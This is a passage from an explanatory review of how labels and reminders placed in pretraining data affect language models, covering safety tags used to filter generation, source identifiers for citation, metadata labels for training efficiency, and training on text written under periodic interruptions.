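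*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses the tag mainly as a warning signal. The researchers inserted it at random positions in unsafe documents, about once every 20 tokens, and never in safe ones. A model that has learned this pattern should give the tag a probability of about 5% at any point in unsafe text and close to zero elsewhere, so the probability is a running estimate of whether the text is unsafe. During generation, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half with the highest tag probability. This wouldn't work if the tag appeared only at the start of a document or were masked from the training loss, because the model wouldn't learn to predict it midway.

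Maini and colleagues compared tagging rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and the 5% rate led to the fewest harmful answers. They also say they compare tag placements, but report results only for the rates. In another test, they trained models further on harmless mathematics and then made harmful requests. A model trained on the tags during pretraining complied about 8% of the time, compared with about 30% for one trained on them only during fine-tuning. The 8% figure matches the result for their full method, which also rewrote harmful documents and added examples of refusals, so the tags may not explain the whole difference.

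The same group later varied when tagging began (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). The search procedure was safest when the tags and other safety data were present from the start, but with ordinary sampling the models were usually safest when this material began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. So a tag that the model predicts well is useful to software that reads the tag's probability, but doesn't necessarily make the model's ordinary output safer.

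### Where a label should stand

The most direct comparison of placements comes from research on citing sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 synthetic documents an identifier, which they placed at the start, at the end or after every sentence. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to predict the identifier along with the text, then asked it to answer questions about facts in the documents and name the source.

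The model trained with the identifier only at the start answered questions much less accurately than models trained with the other placements. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recall facts after an identifier, which the questions didn't include. A developer who includes a reminder in training but omits it in use risks a similar loss of accuracy.

Repeating a document's identifier after every sentence worked far better for citation than placing it once at either end. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of source was right 47% of the time, even for documents whose citations it had never practised. It also answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% after training without identifiers. But repetition increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) reports that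 inserting document titles after each sentence reduced fluency, so it puts them at the end.

These results don't show that a repeated label keeps its influence over a long text. Khalifa and colleagues think repetition helped because it trained the model to name the source after each fact, as the test required. They also got reasonable citations with a single identifier at the end of the document when the model reproduced the rest of the document before naming its source.

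Labels can also make training more efficient. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of web text, with various labels at the start or end of each piece. They masked the labels at the start and trained the model to predict those at the end. Without labels, the average score on nine tests was 46.7%. With them, it was:

| Label | At the start, masked | At the end, learned |
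|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |

Training with the best labels at the start matched ordinary training after 60 billion tokens, and training with the best labels at the end matched it after 80 billion. The two setups differ in both position and masking, so comparing them can't show which one matters. A masked label at the end would teach the model nothing, since no later token could use it. Five meaningless tokens at the start raised the average to 47.1%, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on the label's content.

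In this experiment, the software split long documents into pieces of at most 4,096 tokens and attached the label to each piece, so no token was more than 4,096 tokens from its label. The repeated label was something like a reminder, but the researchers didn't compare this with labelling only the first piece.

They also left the label off 10% of the time, so that the model would still work without one. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes another method, which includes web addresses for the first 90% of training and uses ordinary text for the rest. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability. A developer could omit some reminders in the same way, but omitting one at a time would still leave another a few hundred tokens back. The model would need some long texts with no reminders at all to practise working from a distant prompt.

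### Training on text written under interruptions

Ono Filho's August 2026 study tested whether a model could learn the gains from regular interruptions by training on text it had written under them. The task was again to write bin-packing functions, but here software interrupted Qwen3-8B-Base every 250 tokens with a comment suggesting a new angle. The study then trained a small set of added weights on about 40 of the best functions. The updated model wrote new functions, and the process ran for five cycles. A control version trained on the same number of valid functions chosen at random.

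The test used eight variants of the problem that never appeared in training. The score is the share of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, so lower is better. The untrained model's functions averaged 5.6%, those of the model trained on the best functions averaged 3.9%, and those of the control, which was trained on unselected text, averaged 7.0%. Both trained models wrote several times as many valid functions as the untrained one. Training on unselected text therefore preserved, and probably increased, the number of valid functions, but only training on the best functions improved their average quality.

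Three more runs of the whole procedure gave nearly the same improvement, between 1.8 and 2.0 points. But no function from the model trained on selected examples beat the standard packing rules on these held-out variants. In the original run, 72% of its functions exactly matched the score of the better standard rule, compared with 20% for the untrained model. The average improvement didn't carry over to other families of packing problems.

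Even the shift in the average may depend on details of the set-up. The original runs used a compressed 8-bit version of the model. When Ono Filho repeated the training with different software, higher numerical precision and three cycles, results ranged from 0.9 points better than the untrained model to 0.6 points worse. The cause is unknown.

The study didn't train a model on functions written without interruptions, so it can't show what the inserted comments contributed. Those comments also suggested new ideas rather than repeating an instruction. A direct test of reminders would train three copies of a model on the same long stories, all written with reminders, which would be kept for one copy, masked for another and deleted for the third. A fourth copy would train on stories written from the initial prompt alone. Each copy would then write with the instruction given once, repeatedly and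 not at all. The instruction should again be one that the model can't infer from the earlier text.
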